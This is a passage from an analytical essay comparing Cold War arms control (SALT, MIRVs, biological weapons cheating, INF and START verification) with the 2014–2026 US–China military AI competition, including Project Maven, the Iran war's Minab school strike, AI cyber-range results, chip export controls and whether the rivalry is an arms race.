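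The agreement set no limits on either side's ships, and the United States kept the stronger navy. It lasted because both navies wanted to avoid accidents and because officers could see whether the other side was following the rules. Serious incidents became less common, and the navies continued to consult each other after most other contacts had broken down. Several recent proposals for handling incidents between AI-controlled military systems borrow from the agreement.

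The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War was broader and much vaguer. The two governments promised to consult urgently whenever there was a risk of nuclear war. Four months later they were backing opposite sides in a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Brezhnev suggested sending a joint force to enforce a ceasefire and hinted that he might otherwise act alone. The United States put its forces around the world on a higher alert before replying. The promise to consult did little to resolve the crisis, which passed quickly partly because the United States pressed Israel to stop fighting and the Soviet Union sent no troops.

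In 1975 the United States, Canada and nearly every European state signed the Helsinki Final Act. The signatories accepted that nobody should change Europe's borders by force, which was what Soviet leaders most wanted. They also agreed to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, and they promised to respect human rights. Soviet leaders treated the human rights promise as harmless, but dissidents in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw soon used it to hold their governments to account.

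### The warheads that SALT left free

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. The Interim Agreement limited only launchers, so either side could replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried three or ten warheads.

Multiple warheads weakened crisis stability by making missiles in silos both better weapons for a first strike and better targets for one. In the earlier example of 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos on each side, an attacker used up its whole force to destroy half of the victim's. If every missile instead carries three warheads, each still with an even chance of destroying a silo, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo using only 667 missiles. It destroys about 750 of the victim's missiles, leaving the victim with 250 and itself with 333.

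American planners early on listed "enhancement of a first-strike capability" among the expected benefits of MIRVs, according to a declassified study in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, argued for a ban in 1969 and warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Scientists advising Kissinger thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors on Soviet soil.

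In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban. Kieninger believes Kissinger had made sure Moscow would refuse its terms. The proposal would have stopped testing and deployment, but not production, and it required on-site inspection. The United States was well ahead in testing, so a halt would have left it able to produce a weapon that the Soviet Union had not yet developed. Moscow replied with an equally one-sided proposal to ban production and deployment without inspection, while leaving itself free to test.

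Nixon said privately that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". Kissinger later defended the decision on MIRVs in his Time article *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only new offensive programme that Congress had funded, that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Soviet interest in a ban is hard to judge, since Washington never made an offer designed to be accepted. But in March 1973, a few months before Soviet tests began, Kissinger warned the new head of the SALT delegation that matching the Soviet MIRVs would not help, because equal numbers would still make it "a first strike world again".

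The Pentagon's published estimates of long-range warheads show how little the launcher freeze restrained the total:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| September 1969 | 4,200 | 1,350 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1976 | 8,900 | 3,500 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Norris and Cochran (1997) consider the Pentagon's numbers too low. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, they count 2,550 Soviet warheads at the end of 1972, 7,488 at the end of 1980 and 11,540 in 1989.

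Soviet missiles were also bigger. During the talks Moscow refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation announced its own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviets went on to deploy 360 SS-19s, which were much larger than the missiles they replaced and carried up to six warheads each, and 308 SS-18s, which carried up to ten. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, Western strategists calculated that the SS-18s alone might destroy 65 to 80 per cent of America's silos, with over 1,000 warheads left for other targets.

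American critics of détente called this the "window of vulnerability". *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet records to argue that the danger never existed, because Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence had assumed. Even a successful attack on the silos would have left the American submarines intact. Norris and Cochran estimate that about 60 per cent of these were normally at sea, compared with 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet ones. The Soviet Union depended more on its silos and so had more reason to fear accurate American MIRVs. Each government was much more aware of the threat to its own missiles than of the threat it posed to the other's.

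### A ban without inspection

Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought these weapons added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, and might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

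The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, and it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists found the explanation plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

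Soviet violations of the ABM Treaty were easier to find than work on biological weapons. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, so that they could not guide a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. After years of denials, Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and later dismantled it. A radar the size of an office block is visible from space, but a fermenter that grows anthrax fits inside an ordinary factory and looks much like one that makes vaccine.

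Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but without inspections on either side they had no good way to find out.

### How détente collapsed

At the 1972 summit, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a statement of "Basic Principles", agreeing not to seek advantage at each other's expense. American leaders took this to cover rivalry in the developing world, while Soviet leaders saw no conflict between détente and support for revolutions abroad.

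Angola became independent from Portugal in November 1975, in the middle of a civil war. Cuba sent tens of thousands of troops to support one side, largely on its own initiative at first, and the Soviet Union supplied weapons and later transport. The United States had secretly armed the other side until Congress stopped it. In 1977 and 1978 Soviet weapons and more than 10,000 Cuban troops helped Ethiopia defeat an invasion by Somalia. Americans saw a pattern of Soviet expansion. The Soviets were resentful too, and could reply that Washington had shut them out of Middle East diplomacy after 1973 and was still supporting its own clients.

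Détente had meanwhile been losing support in the United States. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal ceilings of SALT I, and in 1972 Congress insisted that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers. Jackson then used linkage against the White House by sponsoring a law, passed at the end of 1974, that made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on free emigration, above all for Jews. Soviet leaders had been willing to let people leave quietly, but they would not do so publicly under an American law. They rejected the trade agreement, and the number of Jews allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

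Paul Nitze, who had represented the Defense Department at SALT, became one of the treaty's most effective opponents. His biographer notes in *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* that his basic aims had always differed from those of the people in charge. By 1976 President Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, had stopped using the word "détente" in his election campaign.

The SALT II treaty took almost seven years to negotiate. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on its outline at Vladivostok in 1974. In March 1977 the new president, Jimmy Carter, proposed much deeper cuts, and Moscow rejected them as inconsistent with Vladivostok, according to a negotiating history published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Carter and Brezhnev signed a treaty closer to the original outline in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could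 carry several warheads or long-range cruise missiles, and no more than 820 could be land-based missiles with several warheads, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

SALT II dealt with some of the faults of SALT I. It set equal ceilings for both sides, included bombers, and capped the number of warheads on each type of missile. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so negotiators agreed that if either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. But the permitted totals were so high that both arsenals could keep growing.

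SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Soviet leaders had made the main decision to intervene on 12 December, the same day that NATO approved the deployment of new American missiles in Europe. They had little hope left that the Senate would approve the treaty or that trade would improve, so under linkage they had very little to lose by intervening. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

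Both governments nevertheless broadly kept to the SALT II limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but he observed its main limits for five years because the Soviet Union could have added warheads to its large missiles faster than the United States could respond.

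### Able Archer

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. In September 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was due to deploy new Pershing II missiles in West Germany that autumn, and Soviet leaders feared these could reach the Moscow area in about ten minutes.

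In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters practised moving from conventional war to the use of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the Western alert in response.

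Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that it might have put relations on a "hair trigger". Sceptics note that the Soviet military watched such exercises every year, that its response was limited, and that nobody has found evidence that Soviet leaders were preparing to strike first. The sceptics are probably right that war was not imminent, but the episode is still worrying because Perroots acted largely on instinct, and a more conventional response might have looked to Moscow like confirmation that an attack was coming. In the model's terms, bad relations had raised *q*, the estimated chance of attack, while the Pershings gave Soviet leaders reason to doubt they would have time to retaliate.

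### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

In 1979, NATO approved the deployment of American missiles in response to the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. SALT had covered only longer-range missiles. NATO offered to negotiate while it prepared to deploy. In 1981, Reagan proposed that both sides give up all missiles of the SS-20's range. The Soviet Union refused, and it walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983.

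Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and feared an American attack less than his predecessors had. He also reversed the Soviet position on inspection. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors onto its territory at short notice, as part of a 35-nation accord on military exercises.

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors observed the destruction, visited former bases and were stationed outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. A total ban made their job easier, because a single banned missile would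 prove cheating and they did not need to know how many each side had.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, finally limited warheads on long-range forces. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying a total of up to 6,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union had to halve its 308 heavy missiles. The two governments exchanged detailed data, including data from missile tests, and inspectors could look under the nose cone of a chosen missile to count its warheads.

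Even these numbers depended on counting rules. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Norris and Cochran estimate that for most of the Cold War each American bomber on alert carried about 22. The real reductions were still large, and both sides completed them in 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved. New START, the last successor to START I, expired in February 2026.

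Military pressure explains at most half of why Moscow accepted the INF Treaty, although supporters of Reagan's military build-up argue that it forced Moscow to do so. NATO's missiles gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a ban, and the final terms were close to Reagan's 1981 proposal. But Moscow had refused those terms both before and immediately after the missiles arrived, and it accepted them only under a leader who wanted a different relationship with the West.

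### Did détente keep the peace?

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war before, during and after détente, so the absence of war is weak evidence that détente reduced the risk. The near-disasters are slightly more informative. The worst came in 1962 and perhaps 1983, when relations were at their coldest. But the 1973 alert happened in the middle of détente, and there were too few crises to settle the question.

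Détente's practical effects are the better evidence that it reduced the risk of war. Naval officers had rules for close encounters. Neither government still had to guess how many missile silos the other was digging, and each had promised not to blind the other's satellites. These measures addressed the kinds of accidents and misreadings that had been so dangerous during the Cuban missile crisis.

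On a more sceptical reading, détente only recorded a balance that deterrence had already created. This fits the Interim Agreement well, because the United States had settled on 1,054 silos by 1967 and gave up no missile it was planning to build. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority, and Nixon's attitude to MIRVs supports that view. The ABM Treaty is harder to explain this way. The United States had planned up to 12 Safeguard sites, and without a treaty each side would probably have built more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The treaty was possible because of the existing balance, but it also helped to preserve that balance.

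Détente's American critics thought it mainly helped the Soviet Union, which nearly tripled its warheads between 1972 and 1981, gained recognition of Europe's borders and friendly governments in Africa, and cheated on biological weapons. The critics were entirely right about the cheating. Their case on missiles is weaker, because the United States had chosen not to restrict multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), and the ceilings on launchers did stop a Soviet programme that had been adding well over a hundred silos a year. The Helsinki Accords, which recognised the borders, also eventually harmed communist governments more than their opponents.

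### What agreements seem to have needed

The successful limits came when neither side had to give up a lead it valued. The Soviet Union would not freeze its missile force while it was behind, and the United States would not seriously offer to ban MIRVs while it was ahead. Parity could require unequal cuts. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which left both with none of the missiles the treaty banned. China now cites its smaller arsenal as a reason to refuse nuclear limits.

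Governments also had to agree on something they could count. They limited silos before warheads because silos were large, fixed and visible from space, and weapons designers promptly turned to improvements that the limits did not cover. How far an agreement could go depended on how compliance could be checked. Satellites were enough to verify a freeze on launchers, but limits on warheads eventually required inspectors. Where compliance could not be reliably checked, as with biological weapons, a signed agreement offered no protection.

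Domestic support was the condition negotiators could control least. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. Nixon and Reagan had made their names as anti-communists, which made it hard to accuse them of weakness. Carter was easier to accuse, even though SALT II was a more careful treaty than the Interim Agreement that Congress had approved in 1972. Soviet leaders did not face a free vote, but they had to overcome opposition from their own military. Gorbachev could offer inspections that Brezhnev's generals would have resisted.

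These conditions are drawn from few cases, and they may partly have been the result of better relations. By 1991 the Soviet Union badly needed Western help and no longer saw the United States as a mortal enemy, so START I is weaker evidence than SALT of what two confident rivals can agree on. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required the least. It worked between unequal navies, without counts or inspectors, because each side could see when the other's captains broke the rules.

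## The military AI competition between the United States and China, 2014–2026

In November 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, began a search for new military technology that officials soon called the Third Offset. The United States had twice used better technology to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies during the Cold War, first with nuclear weapons and later with guided weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 China had enough guided missiles to threaten American bases and aircraft carriers in the western Pacific. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, hoped that autonomous machines and faster decisions would restore the American advantage and strengthen deterrence without nuclear weapons.

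### From Project Maven to "AI-first"

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its software picked out vehicles and people in the footage. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System now puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and it suggests which unit could strike each target. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

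The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it doesn't ban any weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). A summary from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, gives the central requirement as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness lets the military allow for different situations, since a ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile and a commander choosing a building to bomb usually has longer.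 It also means Chinese officers cannot tell from the directive what American weapons may do without orders.

In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He set up seven projects, including one for fighting with AI-enabled weapons and another for AI agents that help manage battles. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. One of the seven projects, Project Grant, would change deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth did not describe this pressure, but if a rival mistook it for preparations to attack, deterrence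 would become less stable.

Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged the label in court. In June President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Some senators want to write parts of the old policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The bill would also require human judgment in planning attacks, again without defining the term.

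The United States has been slow to field autonomous weapons in the large numbers it announced. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, promised thousands within two years under the Replicator programme, but the military had received only hundreds by the deadline. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with a component in each service (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later the Pentagon was still setting deadlines for putting it together (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

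### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese strategists studied the Third Offset closely. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reports that they also took notice in 2016 when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan mostly concerns the economy, but it also calls for AI in military command, war games and equipment.

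China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects warfare to become "intelligentised", or based on AI, after earlier stages based on machines and then on information networks. President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster progress towards this and wants the PLA largely modernised by 2035 (Qi, 2026, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*). AI would combine reports from many sensors, find the weak points in an enemy's command posts and supply lines, and direct weapons at them, which is much the same as what American officers want from Maven.

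Purchasing records are some of the best public evidence of what AI the PLA is buying. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It was buying software to analyse intelligence, predict equipment breakdowns and steer uncrewed vehicles. Public records leave out secret purchases, and a contract does not show that the product works. In 2025, Reuters found procurement notices that named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the state arms maker Norinco advertised a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model to drive itself.

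The PLA displayed large uncrewed submarines and combat drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The following month, the Communist Party issued guidelines for the next five-year plan that called for faster development of "unmanned and intelligent" forces and of defences against them. China's legislature approved the plan in March 2026.

China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 for its own weapons, although its diplomats have called for human control of military AI. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how its systems would perform. Some Chinese military writers complain that the PLA lacks good data and warn that an enemy could disrupt its networks. Parades and five-year plans are therefore better evidence of China's intentions than of its military capabilities.

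### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 in 38 days. Among them were more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to White House figures in Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 a year later. At the peak, military users were processing about 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.)

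The speed at which small staffs could plan so many strikes is better evidence of Maven's value than the totals are. The totals do not show how many of the targets the United States would have found and hit without AI. American and Israeli aircraft faced weak air defences, and many of the sites had been on target lists for years.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab, on land that had once belonged to a military base. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. An American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The platform for developing targets also carried warnings to recheck old intelligence. Officials ignored them for the sake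 of "expediency", according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Early accounts blamed people for the strike on an Iranian school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported this view from former officers and others who knew about the campaign. By September, Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI was also a cause, along with old intelligence and images. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

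The two explanations are compatible. Maven did not create the error, which people had left in the database, but some of those who might have caught it assumed that the software would. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, warning that AI which merely copies existing military work "can speed up that type of error". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines checking each other will make fewer mistakes than either alone. That is plausible, but only if people have enough time to check. Maven's earlier record does not confirm his claim, since *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the software's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

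By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list. But Iran was still fighting and had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. In early October satellite tracking showed fewer than one tanker a day passing through the strait, compared with about 40 before the war, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That count exaggerates the drop in traffic, because many ships were switching off their transponders. Another estimate put crude exports through the strait at about 40 per cent below the pre-war level.

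AI could not reopen the strait because Iran did not need many weapons to keep it closed. A few mines, small boats or truck-mounted missiles can make the voyage too dangerous for most shipowners, even if American forces destroy thousands of other targets. A longer target list could not make Iran's leaders give in either. "Targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy," said James Mattis, a former defence secretary. The campaign did not topple the regime or secure its enriched uranium, and the US Army used up its stock of one new type of missile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

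A war with China would be a much harder test for Maven. China has far better air defences than Iran and could attack the satellites and networks that supply Maven's data. The missile shortage would also matter more, because faster targeting uses up missiles sooner. The Iran war gives Chinese planners good reason to believe that AI can speed up an American attack, but much less reason to believe it would win a war with China.

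### Cyber operations and the value of a few months

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair their software first, and did not release the model to the public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview took over a small, weakly defended simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had done so.

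Less than eight months later, two models from the American company OpenAI took over the institute's hardest simulated network, which its designers had hardened and built without a deliberate way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both models succeeded, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a real military network would have people watching it.

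A lead of a few months matters more in cyber operations than in tanks or ships. The country with the more advanced AI model can use it to look for flaws in its own networks and repair them before a rival finds them. It can also break into the rival's networks and leave backdoors, which may remain after the rival's models have caught up. The rival cannot easily check how much access the other country has gained, so it may assume the worst.

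In November 2026 the research group METR estimated that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, a country seven months behind would have models that could complete tasks only about a quarter as long.

The country with the lead in cyber operations may still find its advantage hard to use. Software flaws take time to repair even when a model finds them in minutes, and an attack that exploits a secret flaw may reveal it. A lead also does not remove access that a rival already has, and China did not need the best AI to break into American networks. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had already got into the computer systems of water, power and transport companies, probably to prepare for disruption in a crisis.

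### Chips and distillation

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It had previously aimed to stay a few generations ahead in such technologies, but a few weeks before the ban the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slightly weaker ones for China, and in October 2023 the United States restricted those too.

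President Trump changed course in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful though no longer leading chip, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue going to the U.S. government. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it. Chips also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. China also has economic leverage through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, magnets and many weapons. It restricted their export twice in 2025, then suspended the wider restrictions for a year.

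Supporters of chip controls argue that compute is the part of AI that the United States can most easily deny to a rival, because few companies can make the chips. Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and to use the ones they have more efficiently. In the threshold model, effective controls would also raise *c*, the cost of peace to China, and so lower China's threshold for striking first.

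Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which lets a company benefit from a rival's compute without buying the same chips. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid their customers to use distillation to build competing models, but the technique is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

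Who is right affects how long the American lead can last. Blocking access to better models would slow a company that relies on distilling them, but it would have much less effect on a company with good researchers and enough chips of its own.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap in compute is much wider. A 2025 study, partly by Epoch AI researchers, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's AI chips would have about 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026. These figures miss some secret data centres and do not count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the real gap in usable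 compute is probably smaller.

The gap between American and Chinese models has stayed small partly because some Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models (the numbers needed to run them), which lets others build on the work. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web. The lower score was still far above the previous version's 33 per cent.

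### Is it an arms race?

An arms race usually means two rivals building up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Hegseth's 2026 strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race" and makes "dominance" its aim. China has repeatedly denied wanting an arms race, but its military plans call for rapid progress in the same technologies. Each side also responds to the other. Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and China's 2025 guidelines pair intelligent forces with defences against such forces.

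For a long time, low military spending on AI was the sceptics' best evidence that the United States and China were not in an arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI research took up about $5 billion of the American defence budget, or less than 1 per cent. He compared AI to electricity, a general technology with many uses, and concluded that the rivalry did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. His figure is now out of date. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems alone, though that covers hardware as well as AI and so is not directly comparable. Companies still provide most of the money for frontier AI, and they would be spending much of it even without the rivalry.

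In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, an earlier *Foreign Policy* article, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that AI was not a strategic weapon, that it would improve warfare only gradually for the foreseeable future, and that nobody could say what winning would mean. Maven's speed in Iran and the cyber results of 2026 have since undercut the second claim. The third is harder to dismiss, because the United States leads in both models and compute, yet American officials still describe a race with no end in sight.

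CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) accepts that a race for AI dominance is under way and sees no better alternative. Its strongest argument is that near-equality with an uncooperative China would push both countries to lower their standards, so the United States should extend its lead as far as it can. The Soviet-American record gives some reason to doubt this strategy. The Soviet Union would not freeze its missile force while it was behind, and China may also refuse limits that preserve a large American lead.

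Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, rejects the "arms race" label for the most advanced AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who assume it is may start the race they fear. Qi takes a middle position, arguing that China does not seek an arms race but that neither country is willing to look weak, and that both could "win the race but lose security". Qi thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each side also wants to change the balance in its own favour.

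The label "arms race" fits autonomous weapons fairly well by now, since both governments are expanding them with the other in mind. It fits frontier AI less well, because companies are competing mainly for customers and the two governments do not clearly want the same thing. In cyber operations, both sides were breaking into each other's networks long before current AI models existed, and the contest looks more like espionage than an arms build-up.

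If "arms race" is the wrong description of frontier AI, the argument for accepting more risk to stay ahead of China is weaker. The United States could more easily delay a dangerous model or share safety research, because a short delay would not give China a decisive victory. Governments would also do better to make agreements about particular uses, such as autonomous weapons near each other's ships, than to seek a single treaty on AI, which would make as little sense as a single treaty on electricity.

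The military competition would still be dangerous even if no one called it an arms race. Scharre's main worry was that each side, afraid of falling behind, would field AI weapons before testing them properly, which can happen even while spending is low. Each country can carry out part of his remedy alone, because better testing protects its forces from their own malfunctioning weapons whatever the other side does.

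## Whether AI weakens nuclear retaliation, the argument since 2017

The United States and China are competing over military AI with no agreed limit on their nuclear weapons. Deterrence between them depends on each believing that some of the other's weapons would survive an attack. In 2017 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making nuclear weapons much easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. AI has made their argument more urgent, because software can search far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts can.

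In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, even a country far ahead in AI cannot completely dominate a nuclear-armed rival. If AI undermines deterrence, they said, the leading country would have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce the others.

### Unequal arsenals and no treaty

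Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that militaries had about 9,745 nuclear warheads available for use in January 2026. The American total below and the deployed figures for the United States and Russia come from SIPRI data in The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

| | Warheads in the stockpile | Of these, deployed with missiles and aircraft |
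|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | over 1,700 |
| United States | about 3,700 | over 1,700 |
| China | about 620 | 34 at most |

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), it could pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 but would still be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian stockpile. But China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country, mainly because it has built three large silo fields.

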